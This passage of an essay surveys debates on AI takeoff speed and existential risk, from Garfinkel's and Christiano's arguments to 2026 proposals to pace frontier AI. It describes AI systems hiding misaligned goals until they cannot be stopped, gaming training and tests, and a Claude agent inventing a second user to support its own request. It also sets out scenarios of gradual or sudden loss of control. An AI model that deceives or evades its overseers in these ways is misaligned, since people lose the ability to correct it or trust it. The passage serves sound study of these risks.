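Garfinkel answered that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open. A plane with 100 windows has about 10³⁰ arrangements of open and closed windows, and all the windows are closed in only one of them. Yet nobody predicts that planes will fly with open windows, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Machine learning doesn't pick programs at random either. It changes a program in small steps and keeps the changes that score well, so he expected the result to be fairly close to what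 the developers wanted.

The usual reply is that a program can score well for the wrong reason. An AI might behave well in training because it wants what its developers want, or because good behaviour serves some other goal. Nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably enough to tell which. In 2019, researchers at MIRI and elsewhere used the term *mesa-optimisation* for cases where training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. If the system also understands that people would change it if they knew about that goal, it has a reason to hide the goal until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom had called this a *treacherous turn*.

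Garfinkel replied that clumsy lies should come before skilful ones. Children lie a great deal even though adults often catch them, and with millions of AIs in use, people should notice some failed attempts. This prediction has held up well. For example, people noticed when a Claude agent invented a second user to support its own request. But catching a lie doesn't remove its cause, and training an AI against the lies people catch may make it better at lying undetected.

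Garfinkel compared his position to finding a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in the proof of a theorem that may still be true. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He thought the newer arguments, some of which he found more plausible, consisted mostly of a few blog posts.

### Arguments without a jump

In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of *justification drift*, in which a community stays just as interested in a subject while its reasons for that interest keep changing. He thought this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. Adamczewski described such a change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He found that three of the main claims in *Superintelligence* relied on a jump in ability: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people couldn't solve the problem by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn was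 likely.

By 2019, Christiano and Grace still worried about AIs with the wrong goals but no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Other writers worried about people misusing AI, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that most of these arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's.

According to a reader's summary of the essay, the danger changes if there is no jump in AI capability. To dominate the world, one AI has to be far ahead of every other AI, but people lose control if AIs in general are far ahead of them.

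A change of reasons isn't always a bad sign, though the new arguments still have to be sound without relying on the old ones. Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* suggests that readers may have misunderstood the original arguments, or that proponents may have emphasized some of their beliefs over others. Another reader of Adamczewski's essay thought that many people had always considered a jump unlikely but prepared for one because it would be so dangerous.

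Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control of AIs already in wide use. One is slow, and begins when AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than crime, so an AI helping to run a police force might suppress complaints and hide the force's failures. At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as AIs ran more of society, society would become too complicated for people to follow, and they would need AIs to design the corrections too. Those corrections would again aim at something measurable. Many people would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

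The other scenario ends in a sudden breakdown and comes from AIs that seek influence. Such an AI has reason to do well in training, because people give more responsibility to systems that do well. Training therefore doesn't remove it, and tests of good behaviour may only teach it to pass tests. It would be useful and harmless until people could no longer recover from many systems failing at once. A war or a cyberattack might then start a chain of failures, in which influence-seeking AIs stop cooperating because they have more to gain from what comes afterwards.

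Christiano thought a fast takeoff would make both problems worse, and that they might then play out inside one laboratory instead of across the world. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he explained why even a slow loss of control could become permanent. Once people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, AIs are doing almost everything in the world, and they may not want to go back.

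As Garfinkel recounted in his interview, Hanson objected that this is the familiar problem of hiring someone who knows more than you do. Mechanics sell unnecessary repairs and doctors prescribe too many pills, but economists have not found that hiring a more intelligent mechanic or doctor makes this problem worse. Hanson was right that intelligence alone doesn't make an employee dangerous. But a dishonest mechanic's customers can turn to other mechanics, inspectors and courts, and in Christiano's story AIs gradually take over those jobs too.

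The reader who summarised Adamczewski's essay argued that people might not correct the AIs while they were still weak, because the fault may be hard to fix even when everyone can see it, and a faulty AI may still be useful enough to keep. Garfinkel's own example of a problem people can see coming was climate change. People are much better prepared for it than they would be for a sudden change, but they have still not solved it.

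Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) sets out a version of the argument in four premises:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
2. Those AIs will pursue large-scale, long-term goals of their own accord.
3. By default, the goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo called this the *second species* argument, because humans would no longer be the most powerful species. The speed of AI development mainly affects the fourth premise, which also depends on how well people understand the AIs, restrict them and cooperate with one another. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 41% chance. If a gradual takeoff halves the chance of the fourth premise, the conclusion still has a 20% chance. Ngo was least confident in the second premise, and admitted that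 he might have relied too much on comparing AIs with people.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a longer argument with six premises. It builds on the idea that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reasons to seek power over them if the agents' goals were wrong. This idea also applies regardless of how quickly AI improves.

### The early agenda without a fast, local takeoff

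A reason to worry about AI is not automatically a reason to do what the Singularity Institute did. Its main conclusions depended to different degrees on a takeoff that was both fast and confined to one project:

| Early conclusion | If takeoff is gradual but one project leads | If takeoff is fast but many projects share it | If takeoff is gradual and shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's goals must survive its changes to itself | Yes, though people can repair some mistakes | Yes | Yes, though people can repair some mistakes |
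| Its makers have one attempt to specify its values | No, if it accepts correction | Partly: time is short, but no single AI's values decide everything | No, if AIs accept correction |
| The most careful group should build it first | Only if the lead would last | No | No |
| The work should be secret | Partly: secrecy protects the lead but hides mistakes | Mostly no, except to prevent theft | Mostly no, except to prevent theft |
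| Trial and error can't make it safe | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The need for stable goals depends least on an explosion, as one of Adamczewski's readers pointed out. An AI that rewrites itself once a year for thirty years can lose its original goals, just as one that rewrites itself thirty times in an hour can. Speed has more effect on the kind of safeguard needed. If people can inspect each version before it makes the next, they may not need the mathematical proof that the institute wanted.

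Having time to revise an AI's values helps only if the AI lets people revise them. The institute's 2014 technical agenda listed this as the problem of error tolerance. Solving it becomes more important as takeoff gets slower, because it makes a second attempt possible, while a detailed account of what humanity would want becomes less urgent.

The argument for building AGI first weakens the most if there is no explosion. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that a decisive advantage for one party, or a single launch that determines the outcome, arguably requires a large discontinuity. The value of planning for either therefore depends on how likely a discontinuity is, and the researchers thought the chance of one was quite low for a typical technology. But people may race even if coming first would gain them little. One of Adamczewski's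 readers observed that arms races, supposedly a newer worry, depend on people expecting sudden growth to reward whoever moves first.

Secrecy has drawbacks whether takeoff is fast or gradual. Wei Dai pointed out that in cryptography a small team needs outsiders to find its mistakes, and a gradual takeoff gives outsiders time to do so. But a company still has reason to protect its model from theft, because it gains nothing by slowing down to make the model safer if a less careful rival can steal it.

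Some distrust of trial and error is justified even in a gradual takeoff, because the first AI able to overpower people has an option no earlier AI had. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book for moving straight from current models to a strong superintelligence. It argues that the period in between is crucial because people could use vast amounts of AI labour to make the next model safe, then use that model to help with the one after. It also notes that Yudkowsky considers the question of a discontinuity unimportant.

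How well this would work depends on how reliable each step is. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of passing a serious fault unnoticed into the next model, the chance of avoiding such a fault throughout is about 60%. If the risk at each step is 0.5%, the chance of avoiding one is about 95%. Gradual progress helps a great deal if smaller steps are much safer and somebody takes the time to check each one.

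Extra years don't guarantee that anyone will solve the safety problem. One of Adamczewski's readers was confident that a takeoff would be slow enough only if it lasted 200 years. The reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning research and others speeding it up in the hope that more capable systems would help solve the problem.

### A wait before the next model

By 2026, people inside AI companies were asking for time to make such checks. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July signed by more than 1,100 employees, called for an international project, with American support, to find ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

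Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would make the leading companies assess their models' risks and accept outside testers and evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

The 90-day wait has the greatest effect if AI is speeding up its own development. If each new model takes a year to build, the wait makes the cycle about 25% longer. If AIs have cut the building time to 30 days, it makes the cycle four times as long. No company could complete more than about four cycles in a year, however fast the AIs worked.

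The fear of a fast takeoff has therefore returned, but the remedy now proposed, slowing development, would not have worked on a seed AI. Such a program would install each improvement in itself while running, leaving no gap in which to make it wait. The nearest early equivalent is Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal that a program count its own improvements and stop to call its programmers when there were too many. The assumption that one project will leave the rest behind has not returned. The institute had hoped to win the race, whereas Amodei's plan would slow several companies at the same time.

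A limit on the number of cycles doesn't limit how much a model improves in each one. Four cycles that each doubled a model's abilities would make it sixteen times as capable within a year. The limit's effect also depends on what counts as a "much stronger" model, since a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to established firms shaping their industry's rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford assessments and inspectors more easily than new competitors can, and a slower race may benefit whoever is ahead. But the wait would also restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a rule that benefits a company can still address a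 real danger.

Amodei opposes a general pause, while MIRI wants an international halt. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to make a modern AI do what its builders intend, 90 days of testing might show that a model is unsafe without showing how to fix it. A law in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to continue. If rivals are about six months behind, two 90-day waits could use up the leader's advantage unless those rivals had to wait too.
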